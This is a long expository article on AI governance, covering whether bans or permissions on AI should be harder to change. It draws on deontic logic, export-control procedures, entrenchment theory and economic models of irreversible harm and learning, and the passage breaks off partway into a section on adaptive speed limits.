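# Asymmetric Revisability in AI Governance: Whether Bans or Permissions Should Be Easier to Change

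## What does it mean for a ban or a permission to be easier to change?

Governments and companies revise their rules about artificial intelligence, and revision is often harder in one direction than in the other. Asymmetric revisability is a difference in how hard it is to change bans compared with permissions, or to make rules stricter compared with making them looser. For example, the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, let a committee add a company to the Entity List, an export blacklist, by majority vote but require a unanimous vote to remove it. When all five departments that can sit on the committee take part, three can add a company and any one can block its removal.

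A prohibition, or ban, is a rule that forbids an activity. A permission is anything that leaves an activity allowed, with or without conditions, whether a rule, a licence or the absence of any law on it. Tightening means any change that forbids more or attaches more conditions, so it includes withdrawing a permission as well as adding a ban. Loosening means any change that allows more. These wider terms cover cases like the Entity List. A listing requires exporters to apply for a licence to trade with the company, under a review policy that the committee chooses. That is a tightening, even though it does not strictly forbid the trade.

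### Frozen lists and ratchets

People who say that bans should be hard to change can mean two different things. They may want a frozen list of bans, which can be altered only through a slow or demanding procedure, such as new legislation or a unanimous vote. Adding a ban to a frozen list is as hard as removing one. Or they may want a ratchet, which allows change in only one direction, as when a legislature lets an agency add bans but never lift them. Either design could satisfy someone who fears that lobbyists will get a ban repealed, but a frozen list would seriously hinder the response to a new danger that no existing ban covers, while a ratchet would not.

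There are four operations to keep track of, and each design slows or blocks a different pair of them.

| Operation | Direction | Frozen list of bans | Frozen list of permissions | Ratchet that only tightens | Ratchet that only loosens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a ban | Tightening | Slow | No effect | Free | Blocked |
| Lift a ban | Loosening | Slow | No effect | Blocked | Free |
| Grant a permission | Loosening | No effect | Slow | Blocked | Free |
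| Withdraw a permission | Tightening | No effect | Slow | Free | Blocked |

Actual institutions tend to slow changes that a strict ratchet would block. The US export committee also keeps a list of validated end-users, foreign buyers cleared in advance to receive specified goods. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant this status and a majority vote to remove it. The Entity List has the opposite voting rules, but both lists make tightening easier than loosening because one contains restrictions and the other permissions. One therefore needs to know what a list contains to judge whether easy additions favour tightening. The Entity List does not fit the table perfectly, since modifying an entry also takes a unanimous vote, even when the change would make the entry stricter.

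### Silence, express permission and defaults

The table treats a ban and a permission as two separate entries in a rulebook, but often there is only one entry or none. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) in 1951, first defined an act p as permitted exactly when there is no obligation to refrain from it (Pp = ¬O¬p). He later rejected this definition. *The Analysis of Norms* (1963), a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, gives the reason that nobody can list all possible acts, because new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change. His example is that nobody could get drunk before the discovery of distilling, although beer and wine are in fact older.

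Von Wright called an act weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, even if no lawgiver has ever thought about it. He called an act strongly permitted if no rule forbids it and the authority has also brought it under a rule, roughly by considering the act and deciding to allow it.

This matters for revision because a weak permission is not a rule, so there is nothing to repeal, and the only way to end it is to add a ban. If adding a ban takes an act of parliament, then so does withdrawing a weak permission, and two rows of the table describe the same change. A strong permission can be repealed, but the effect depends on the default, which is what applies to an activity that no rule mentions. Repeal is enough to stop the activity if the default is "banned unless allowed", as in a licensing system, but if the default is "allowed unless banned", the activity stays weakly permitted and stopping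 it still requires a ban. The default also determines whether new activities are allowed when a list is frozen. They are allowed if the list is of bans and the default is "allowed unless banned", and banned if the list is of permissions and the default is "banned unless allowed".

Von Wright noticed an asymmetry between the two defaults. Taken literally, "whatever is not permitted is forbidden" can be impossible to follow. If no rule mentions an act, there is no permission to do it or to refrain from it, so the principle forbids both. It is consistent only if restricted, for instance to forbid *doing* whatever lacks a permission while leaving people free to refrain. "Whatever is not forbidden is permitted" needs no such restriction, since a person can be permitted both to do something and to refrain from it.

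For people who make rules under delegated power, the natural default may be the opposite of everybody else's. In *Norms of Higher Order*, a later chapter of the same book, von Wright found it much more natural to say that a rule-maker may do only what a higher rule permits, though he left open whether this view of subordinate authorities was altogether reasonable. Both defaults can apply to a new AI capability. A developer may use it because no rule forbids it, while an agency may be unable to ban it because no law gives the agency that power. Tightening the rules is then slow, even though nobody decided that it should be.

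The legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio held that permissive rules are subsidiary: lawmakers need them to repeal an earlier command or make an exception to one. Eugenio Bulygin showed in 1986 that expressly permitting what no rule forbids can also be useful, because it can keep a lower authority's later ban from taking effect. *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) recounts his example, a game. Rex, a king, appoints a Minister whose commands bind the subjects as if Rex had given them, but who cannot change what Rex himself has commanded or permitted. Rex permits hunting on Saturday. The Minister then bans hunting for the whole week, and the ban has no effect on Saturday.

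Nobody had forbidden Saturday hunting when Rex permitted it, so the permission changed nothing at first. It mattered later, because it limited what the Minister could forbid. Hansen and van der Torre describe this with two grades of redundancy. A rule is weakly redundant if deleting it would not change the consequences of the present rules, and strongly redundant if that would still be true whatever rules were added later. Rex's permission is only weakly redundant, and a higher authority can issue such a permission to stop lower authorities from legislating against it.

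A strong permission is therefore one way to make tightening hard, but only for some people. The Minister cannot ban Saturday hunting, but Rex can still change his mind. Similarly, a national law that expressly allows some use of AI could prevent a regional government or regulator from banning it, if the law ranks above their rules. The national legislature would be as free to ban it as before. The effect also depends on the type of permission. In von Wright's scheme, a bare toleration commits only the authority that gives it, whereas a right also prohibits others from hindering its holder.

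### What else changes when a rule goes

Lifting a ban is ambiguous for a related reason. Von Wright described two concepts of cancelling a rule: cancelling a ban can remove it and leave no rule in its place, or it can create a permission to do what the ban forbade. He did not say which concept a state's law follows, but the difference matters in practice wherever several authorities share a field. A subordinate regulator with the necessary power can bring the ban back if the repeal only removed it, but not if the repeal created a permission from a higher authority.

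Carlos Alchourrón, with whom Bulygin had written an influential book on systems of norms, took up a harder problem with the logician David Makinson in the early 1980s. Rules in combination imply further rules that nobody enacted, so removing one of these consequences means deciding which of the enacted rules has to give way. Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Change*, illustrate the difficulty with Brazil. One rule makes Brasilia the capital, and another places the federal administration in the capital. Suppose that lawmakers now order the administration to Rio de Janeiro. The order contradicts neither rule alone, only what the two imply together. There are three ways out:

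- keep Brasilia as the capital and drop the rule that ties the administration to the capital;
- keep the tie and drop the rule that makes Brasilia the capital;
- drop both.

Logic doesn't determine which of them to choose, so a court or an official has to decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson studied legal codes before publishing a general theory of belief change with Peter Gärdenfors in 1985, which is still the core of that field.

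Changing a legal definition can have effects its drafters did not intend. Maranhão and colleagues give the example of software, which a 1994 international treaty classed as literary work. This extended copyright protection to software, as intended, but it also brought in the "moral rights" of authors, including the right to regret a work and withdraw it from distribution. Several jurisdictions then had to exclude software from some of these rights. The same could happen with an AI law in which many duties depend on one definition. Whoever can amend the definition can tighten or loosen all of those duties at once without changing the list of bans.

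### Measuring how hard a change is

Rules can be compared by who must agree to a change, what evidence its supporters must provide, and how long it takes. The useful measure of time is the revision lag, the period between recognising that a rule is wrong and the corrected rule taking effect. All three should be assessed separately for tightening and loosening, because the asymmetry is the difference between them.

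Adding a company to the Entity List and removing one differ mostly in who must agree. The BIS regulations give the committee 30 days to vote once its chair has circulated a proposal, whether the proposal is to add or to remove. A company that wants to come off the list files a request with supporting information and cannot appeal the final decision. Removal requires a unanimous vote, but an agency that loses a vote can take the matter to higher bodies, which do not have to be unanimous, and in the end to the President. One objecting department can therefore delay a removal but cannot be sure of preventing it. The 30 days are only part of the revision lag, because they start when the chair circulates a proposal, which may be long after somebody first saw that the entry was wrong.

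### Legal and practical reversibility

A change can be easy to make in law but have little practical effect. The standard example in AI is model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. A government that allows developers to publish weights can later withdraw that permission, but it cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

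The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained why releasing model weights is hard to undo in a report required by a 2023 executive order. Developers who release weights cannot rescind access to them or moderate how people use them. A distribution platform such as Hugging Face can take a model down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can share it by other means. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can also bypass built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it further). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, argues against prohibiting open weights but grants that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

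Repealing a rule normally affects only the future, while a court that annuls a rule can sometimes treat it as invalid from the day it was enacted, as Maranhão and colleagues explain. But even annulment reverses only legal effects, so it cannot remove a file from a stranger's hard drive.

Withdrawing the permission would still have some effect. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that most people get such models from a hosting platform or run them on rented cloud servers, and that a US ban can reach both kinds of company. Banned models would go underground and lose most of their ordinary users. The article concedes that companies and customers outside US jurisdiction are harder to reach. NTIA lends the argument some support, noting that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects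 how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. Such measures are less effective against small models.

The recent record of voluntary removal is poor. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the platform had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that somebody had stripped out their safeguards, and many were still there in November. This is evidence of how a platform applies its own content policy. A legal ban with penalties might well get more of these models removed, at least from that platform.

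A ban on publishing weights is much easier to undo in practice than a permission to publish them. A developer who still holds the weights can publish them the day after the ban ends, though the lost time may be worth a great deal. For the same reason, NTIA concluded that restrictions work best on models that are not yet widely available. But it also recognized that the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after the release.

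Four kinds of AI rule combine these features in different ways. The EU AI Act bans certain practices outright, but the European Commission can change some of its other provisions through delegated acts, which amend non-essential parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. US export controls determine which advanced chips and related technology companies may send abroad, and to whom, partly through lists that officials amend. Compute thresholds place a model or its developer under extra rules once training has used more than a set amount of computation, and that amount stays fixed until somebody changes it. Frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, specify which capabilities require which safeguards, and the companies that publish these policies can rewrite them.

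## Why make a rule hard to change on purpose?

A legislature that makes a rule hard to change gives up some of its power to act later. It may do so because it foresees wanting to make a bad decision, because its plans work only if other people believe in them, because investors and users need to know that the rule will last, or because it wants to protect the rule from lobbying. Each of these reasons can support a hard-to-change ban or a hard-to-change permission, depending on where the pressure to change the rule comes from.

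### Temptation

Binding oneself in advance is called precommitment, and the usual illustration is the story of Ulysses and the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him however much he begs. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, described the person who needs precommitment as someone who now prefers to frustrate his own later preferences. One of his examples is a traveller who asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch a late movie.

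A legislature might make a rule hard to change because it expects to be tempted to change it later. For example, it might ban police from using live facial recognition and make the ban hard to lift, knowing that it would want to do so after a terrorist attack. It might also make it hard to revoke people's freedom to discuss politics with chatbots if it foresees that a scandal would make it want to censor those conversations.

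In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) opens with a question he asks his students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses's earlier judgment is better informed because Circe has already told him about the Sirens. But a legislature often learns more about a technology after it passes a law, so its later judgment may be the better one. Schelling also saw the danger that the "wrong self" might bind the other first. A legislature could do this by freezing a ban that it passed in a panic. Schelling also imagined a smoker who arranges to pay a penalty whenever he smokes, and then learns from new research that tobacco does not harm him. He asked whether anyone could design a way out of a commitment meant to have none, and he left the question open. The same problem is hard to solve for AI rules because an official who has new evidence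 and an official who has given in to pressure will both ask to change the rule.

It is also doubtful whether legislatures bind themselves at all. Jon Elster treated constitutions as precommitment devices in a 1979 book, but he was more sceptical in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that political actors only want to tie other people's hands. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and pointed out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

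One real case of self-binding, mentioned in *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002), is the closing of US military bases. Members of Congress could agree that some bases had to close, but each expected to give in to local voters, so Congress gave the task to an outside body. A later majority could still have repealed the arrangement, though doing so would have been politically harder.

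### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government may need to bind itself even if its goals never change, because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow.

Suppose it would be best to have no houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is worth building dams to protect them. The government announces that it will build no dams. Builders realise that the government will change its mind once the houses exist, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams. The government has made the best available decision at each point, yet the outcome is worse than if it had banned the houses at the start.

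Kydland and Prescott's two-period model shows exactly what goes wrong. The government chooses a policy π₁ now and π₂ later, and people make decisions x₁ and x₂ in the same two periods. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how those decisions respond to policy, and S measures how good the outcome is for society. When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so a government that picks the best π₂ at that moment ignores the effect that people's expectation of π₂ had on x₁. The term it leaves out is:

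∂X₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how strongly early decisions respond to expected later policy. The term in brackets is how much those decisions matter to society, both directly and through their effect on later decisions. If either is zero, the government loses nothing by deciding afresh each time. The case for a binding rule is therefore strongest where people look ahead and make early decisions with large effects, as AI developers do when they build data centres.

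A company may develop a product for a banned use because it expects legislators to give way once the product has eager customers. A ban that is hard to change gives it less reason to start. For permissions, the worry is expropriation. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but inventors who foresee this will invent less, which is why governments grant patents. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that companies in the 1970s were not investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls. An AI developer might likewise hold back if it expects the government to withdraw its permission, or take its profits, after it has invested.

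This is an argument for commitment, and a government can commit itself to a rule that changes with circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances if it does so in advance. For example, a law could ban a type of AI system and specify which test results would end the ban. But this works only for circumstances the drafters foresaw. A regulator who is still learning about a technology faces a different problem, and a theorem on time consistency by Koh and Sanguanmoo is relevant to it.

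Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. In AI law, such a delay would add two years to the time each ordinary correction takes, so the scope of the emergency exception would matter a great deal. If officials could use the exception only to tighten restrictions, the rule would be asymmetric even if the two-year delay applied equally to tightening and loosening.

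### Reliance

Posner and Vermeule note that a creditor might charge a government lower interest if repudiating the debt required a supermajority. The same reasoning applies to permissions. Suppose an AI diagnostic service costs 100 to build and earns 150 if its permission lasts, but nothing if the government withdraws it. A company that cares only about expected profit will build the service if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is below one third. Freezing the permission could persuade the company to build the service, but would also keep it on the market if it turned out to do 400 of harm to patients.

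Users rely on permissions too, including people who want protection from censorship. A permission that cannot be changed binds even the authority that granted it, whereas Rex could still end the Saturday hunting he had permitted.

Reliance can also be a reason to make a ban hard to repeal, although people usually cite it on behalf of investors. Someone who posts family photographs online because the law forbids companies to build face-recognition databases from them cannot take the photographs back if the ban is repealed. Repeal would also hurt a company that invested in a lawful alternative to a banned product.

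How far this justifies freezing a rule depends on what it costs people to adapt to a change. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) distinguishes variable transition costs, which grow with the size of a legal change, from fixed ones, which do not. Variable costs strengthen the case for entrenchment (Gilbert's word for insulating law from change), but fixed costs weaken it, because an outdated law then needs one major change and entrenchment encourages only minor ones. Recertification is a fixed cost if every developer has to recertify its products after any rule change, however small. Grandfathering protects existing investments while leaving the legislature free to change the rule for newcomers, but it leaves any harm from the exempted products in place.

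Popular permissions may also need little legal protection. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, by legal rules, from functional entrenchment, by other means, and find only a weak case for policing the first but not the second. Once hospitals depend on an AI service, a government will find it hard to withdraw permission for it, even if the law requires only a simple majority. Permission for an unfamiliar technology with few users lacks this protection.

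### Lobbying

A ban often passes when the public is paying attention. The public then loses interest, while the companies that want the ban lifted can keep lobbying for years because each has a lot of money at stake. If repeal requires a two-thirds vote, the companies have to persuade many more legislators. A permission that is hard to revoke can similarly protect small developers against larger ones that lobby for licensing rules only they can afford.

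But lobbyists may want frozen rules too. A favourable rule is worth more to them if it is hard to repeal, so they may spend more to get it. Posner and Vermeule reply that lobbyists would then spend less on defending the rule, and that over time this saving might roughly offset the extra spending. They give no figures, and their reply doesn't address whether the resulting rule is any good. Freezing also shifts lobbying to the drafting stage. A company that cannot hope for repeal will fight harder to keep its product off a list of bans, and if it succeeds, freezing the list makes that omission hard to change too.

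Michael Rappaport's *James Buchanan and Supermajority Rules*, in Law & Liberty, recommends supermajority rules where special interests mostly favour passing legislation. By extension, loosening a rule should be harder than tightening it where organised groups mostly want to loosen, and easier where they mostly want to tighten. In AI policy the same group can want both, as this table of likely incentives suggests.

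| Group | What it could gain from easy loosening | What it could gain from easy tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated industries | Repeal of bans on their products | Restrictions on foreign competitors |
| Established AI developers | Fewer duties of their own | Licensing costs that smaller rivals cannot bear |
| Security agencies | Exemptions for surveillance and military uses | Quick controls on what rivals abroad can buy |
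| The general public | Useful tools and relief from censorship | Quick protection from newly discovered harms |

The public has something to gain in both columns but is the hardest of the four groups to organise. Security agencies have a different advantage because they can cite secret evidence that nobody outside government can check. An industry lobby for loosening and a security lobby for tightening may partly offset each other, but only on subjects where both are active.

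In these works, the case for freezing rules to protect them from lobbyists rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Posner and Vermeule observe that the United States has few entrenched statutes in force, partly because the law disallows them, so there are few to compare with ordinary statutes.

### The dead hand

US constitutional law holds that one legislature may not bind its successors, and Posner and Vermeule argued for abandoning that principle. Their example is a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the requirement itself. The traditional objection is that such a law lets legislators who have died or left office overrule the current majority.

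Their answer is that every law constrains the future. A legislature could instead replace the park's concrete paths with gravel, and a later majority that wanted bicycles might be unwilling to pay for new paving. They argue that if the gravel is acceptable, the two-thirds rule should be too. But a majority of 60 per cent can pay for new paving, whereas under the two-thirds rule it cannot lift the ban however much it is willing to spend.

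Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, take a middle position. They would presume against entrenching a measure unless it passed by the same supermajority that its repeal would require. Otherwise a bare majority could protect its own preferences. The supermajority vote should also produce better rules, which compensates for the danger of being stuck with them. Applied to a list of bans, their test favours a frozen list, where additions and removals are both hard, over a ratchet, where only removals are hard. The Entity List would fail because it requires a majority vote to add an entry but a unanimous vote to remove one. To pass, it would have to make additions as hard as removals. However, Rappaport and McGinnis were writing about statutes, not committees.

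### Locked-in errors

Another chapter of Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who admired the Persians for having laws that even their kings could not repeal. Spinoza's source was the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, in which such a law does harm. Officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade the king to sign an irrevocable ban on praying to anyone but himself. The king regrets the ban when he learns that Daniel has broken it, but he cannot repeal it and has to send Daniel to the lions.

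Posner and Vermeule defend a legislature's power to freeze rules, but they accept that a frozen rule prevents a later majority from using what it has learned. They say that one must weigh this drawback against the benefits of commitment case by case. They also note that Congress adds sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date, where it wants more flexibility than usual. AI seems to call for that flexibility, because regulators learn so much after a rule takes effect. One can accept the argument for the power to freeze rules and still think that AI is a bad place to use it. Holden Karnofsky has also argued against rigid commitments by AI companies.

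A rule that is merely hard to change can also go wrong gradually. Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, imagines a tax rate of 1 per cent and three legislators who would prefer 2, 10 and 20 per cent. Under majority rule they might move to 10. If they must be unanimous, they can only move to about 2, because the first legislator will block anything much higher. If each then wants a rate one point higher, they can move to 3, but the other two legislators are as dissatisfied as before. When opinion keeps moving in one direction, the law is neither stable nor responsive. AI rules are vulnerable to this if growing capabilities keep pushing opinion the same way.

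The difficulty of changing a rule may change over time. In *Amending the Constitution*, Dixon and Holden (2009) use a voting model to show that the US Constitution's amendment requirements became harder to meet as the voting bodies grew, even though the required fractions stayed the same.

### Evasion

People who cannot change a rule may find ways around it. In Posner and Vermeule's park example, a later legislature could reclassify modern bicycles as "shmicycles", order the police to ignore cyclists, or cut taxes for anyone fined for cycling. They do not think this defeats entrenchment, because courts and legislatures already have to recognise disguised conflicts between laws. But they take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes, and without some enforcement a determined majority could largely ignore them.

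Even when a ban is hard to change, officials can weaken it by not enforcing it. A regulator that thinks a ban on some AI system is out of date can stop investigating violations, and the people the ban was supposed to protect may never find out. Permissions that are hard to change are less vulnerable to this, because officials usually have to act to undermine them, for example by imposing a new tax or a safety condition that no product can meet, and a developer can challenge that action in court.

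## What do models of learning and irreversible harm recommend?

Even a regulator free from lobbying has to decide whether to allow a technology before it knows whether the technology is dangerous. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1970s. Their advice depends mainly on whether the regulator can undo a mistake and whether it learns more by permitting the technology or by waiting.

### The value of waiting

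Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that a government could develop now or later but could never restore. Claude Henry studied the same problem that year. If the government expects to learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits misses, because the government could no longer use the new information once it had developed the land. This benefit is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists even for a planner who is not averse to risk.

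Suppose a government has to decide whether a developer may publish the weights of a new model. There is a 90 per cent chance that the model is safe, in which case publishing it brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it does 60 of harm in each. Publishing at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 per period, or 6 in total. But suppose the government will find out at the end of the first period whether the model is safe. If it waits, it gives up the expected gain of 3 in the first period and then allows publication only if the model is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is better, even though publishing at once has a positive expected value.

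A government that waited and learned nothing would expect 3 from publishing in the second period. The information raises this to 9, so the quasi-option value is 6. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use in investment theory, which is the net gain from waiting. Here the net gain is 6 − 3 = 3, because the government loses 3 in the first period by waiting. Someone who argues for a ban by citing only the quasi-option value leaves out this loss.

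If the government could recall the weights, it should let the developer publish immediately. Its expected payoff would be 3 in the first period and 9 in the second, because it would withdraw the model as soon as it learned that the model was harmful. Waiting is valuable in this example only because publication is irreversible.

Irreversibility can also count against a ban. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like the damage it prevents, may be irreversible. A company that closes a research group because of a ban may be unable to reassemble it later, and a patient may die because a diagnostic tool was banned. The choice is also rarely between a full ban and full permission. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a planner can choose how much to develop. An AI regulator can often choose how much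 to allow by permitting a small trial.

### Defaults and revision lags

In these models, the planner acts as soon as it learns something. Real regulators have a revision lag, which may be longer for lifting a ban than for imposing one, or the reverse. A simple calculation shows how these lags affect the choice of default.

Suppose a new capability appears that no rule mentions. Let p be the probability that it is harmful, h the harm it then does each month, and K any irreversible loss on top of that. Let b be its monthly benefit if it is safe. T-tighten and T-loosen are the revision lags in months. If the default is permissive, the expected cost of error is the harm done before a ban takes effect:

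p × (h × T-tighten + K)

If the default is restrictive, it is the benefit lost before a permission takes effect:

(1 − p) × b × T-loosen

The table takes p = 0.1, h = 20 and b = 3.

| Months to tighten | Months to loosen | K | Cost of permissive default | Cost of restrictive default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 0 | 48 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 24 | 600 | 72 | 64.8 |

The expected loss under each default depends on only one of the lags. A country that allows whatever it has not banned needs to tighten quickly, and gains nothing here from loosening quickly. The reverse is true of a country that bans whatever it has not allowed. With equal lags and no irreversible loss, a permissive default is better on these figures, since the expected loss is 2 a month from a wrong permission and 2.7 from a wrong ban. A restrictive default becomes better once tightening takes more than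 1.35 times as long as loosening.

In the last row, an irreversible loss reverses the result whenever K exceeds 528, even though tightening takes only six months. The formula counts all of K however fast the regulator acts, which suits a loss that occurs on the first day, such as the publication of dangerous weights. But many irreversible losses become more likely the longer a permission lasts. If a harmful capability had a 2 per cent chance each month of causing the loss of 600, the expected loss under the permissive default in the last row would be about 19 instead of 72, again much lower than under the restrictive default. Fast tightening is therefore a good substitute for a ban against accidents that take time to happen, but not against harm that is complete on release.

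### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

The calculation assumes that everybody knows the truth as soon as the capability appears, and that only procedure delays the change. Usually somebody has to discover the truth first, and the default can affect how long that takes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two ways of learning. Learning by doing comes from developing a technology further or using it more widely. Learning by waiting comes with time while the technology's scale stays the same, for example because researchers keep testing it.

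Suppose it takes 12 months to discover whether the capability in the last row of the table is harmful. If people can discover this either by using it or by testing it in a laboratory, the expected loss is now 0.1 × (20 × 18 + 600) = 96 under the permissive default and 0.9 × 3 × 36 = 97.2 under the restrictive one, so the two are nearly equal. But if people can discover it only through use, a complete ban prevents the discovery and stays in place for as long as its supporters insist on evidence. Over ten years, the expected loss from the ban would be 0.9 × 3 × 120 = 324.

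The absence of accidents under such a ban is no evidence of safety, since a safe technology and a harmful one would both have caused none. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, expresses this with Bayes' rule. Let μ be the initial probability of harm and x the extent of adoption, from 0 to 1. If the technology is harmful, society finds out with probability x. If no harm comes to light, the revised probability is:

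μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

If the initial estimate of the probability of harm (μ) is 10 per cent, adopting the technology in half of its possible uses without any sign of harm lowers the estimate to about 5 per cent. If the technology is not used at all (x = 0), the estimate does not change. A ban in only one country is less of an obstacle to learning, because its officials can watch what happens in places where the technology is legal.

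Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this thinking to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Writing in June 2026, they judged the letter premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The knowledge gained supports learning by doing. The lack of harm is a weaker reason, because taking the risk may have been a bad decision even though it turned out well.

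### How much to permit before the evidence arrives

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume learning by waiting. Every sector of their economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. There is a probability μ that the new technology will cause a disaster, and if so, the disaster arrives at a rate λ. Each sector that is using the technology at that point has a probability η of being unable to switch back. While no disaster occurs, the planner grows more confident:

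dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their illustration, μ starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is going to happen, takes 20 years on average to occur. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce μ to about 8 per cent.

A sector should adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds μλη multiplied by the loss it would suffer if it were stuck with the technology after a disaster. Sectors with little potential damage therefore go first, and the rest follow as confidence grows. In the same illustration, half of the sectors get stuck and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay matters little to someone who expects very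 large gains later. This holds only if the potential damage exceeds what the technology produces; if the damage is smaller, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

The decades depend on assumed numbers, and nobody has measured λ for AI, so the pattern of revision is more instructive. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-damage sectors choose freely and barring the others until a later date. This regulator plans to loosen gradually. The only sudden change it may have to make is a tightening if the disaster occurs, because the model contains no other bad news. Every sector that can still switch back should then do so at once.

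Gans reaches different conclusions by assuming learning by doing. His model has two periods, and the technology, if harmful, does more damage than good. The table below shows the best level of adoption in the first period, assuming a benefit of 3 and damage of 20 per period at full adoption, with no discounting.

| Probability of harm | Nothing to learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
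|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| 16% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the probability of harm is 20 per cent, adoption has an expected loss of 1 in the first period (3 − 0.2 × 20). It is still worthwhile if society can reverse it, because there is an 80 per cent chance of learning that the technology is safe and gaining 3 in the second period. When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner holds back a little, and a mildly pessimistic one permits a substantial trial that it would otherwise have refused. Only the most pessimistic of the three keeps a complete ban.

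The choice between the two models depends on what laboratory tests can reveal. Gans thinks that prior testing works where a product behaves the same way after release, as with drugs and building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response, as students may when a chatbot can write their essays. By this reasoning, evaluators could more easily produce the evidence to lift a ban on an AI model that might help design pathogens than on one that might make its users lonely.

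*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) lets the regulator choose the size of a trial. A trial with m users produces useful information with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees it. Because α is less than 1, the first users add the most to this probability. If α is 0.5, a trial with 1 per cent of κ has a 10 per cent chance of success. This is why some trial is always worthwhile in the main model, however large the risk appears, provided that the results might justify a release and the regulator can reverse the trial.

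The developer in this model is more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. A tax on actual harm does too little to deter a developer who expects no harm. A tax adjusted to the developer's beliefs gives it a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. The regulator does better to limit the size of the trial and then either approve a full release or order a withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a limited release. Anthropic chose that restriction itself, so the example is better evidence for limited trials than for having a regulator control them.

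Guerreiro and colleagues' policy works only if the regulator can withdraw a permission as readily as it can grant one. If the law made withdrawal slow, the harm from a failed trial would continue in the meantime, and a cautious regulator would have to make the trial smaller or refuse it. They also consider releases that nobody can reverse, and conclude that the regulator should allow those with a positive expected value and forbid the rest. But they model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any benefit from waiting and releasing the product later, the benefit Arrow and Fisher were measuring.

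### Adaptive speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covered only learning by doing. In the new model, an AI firm chooses the level of a technology, ℓ, each period. The level can stand for how capable the technology is or how widely people use it. The firm can raise the level or keep it the same, but never lower it.

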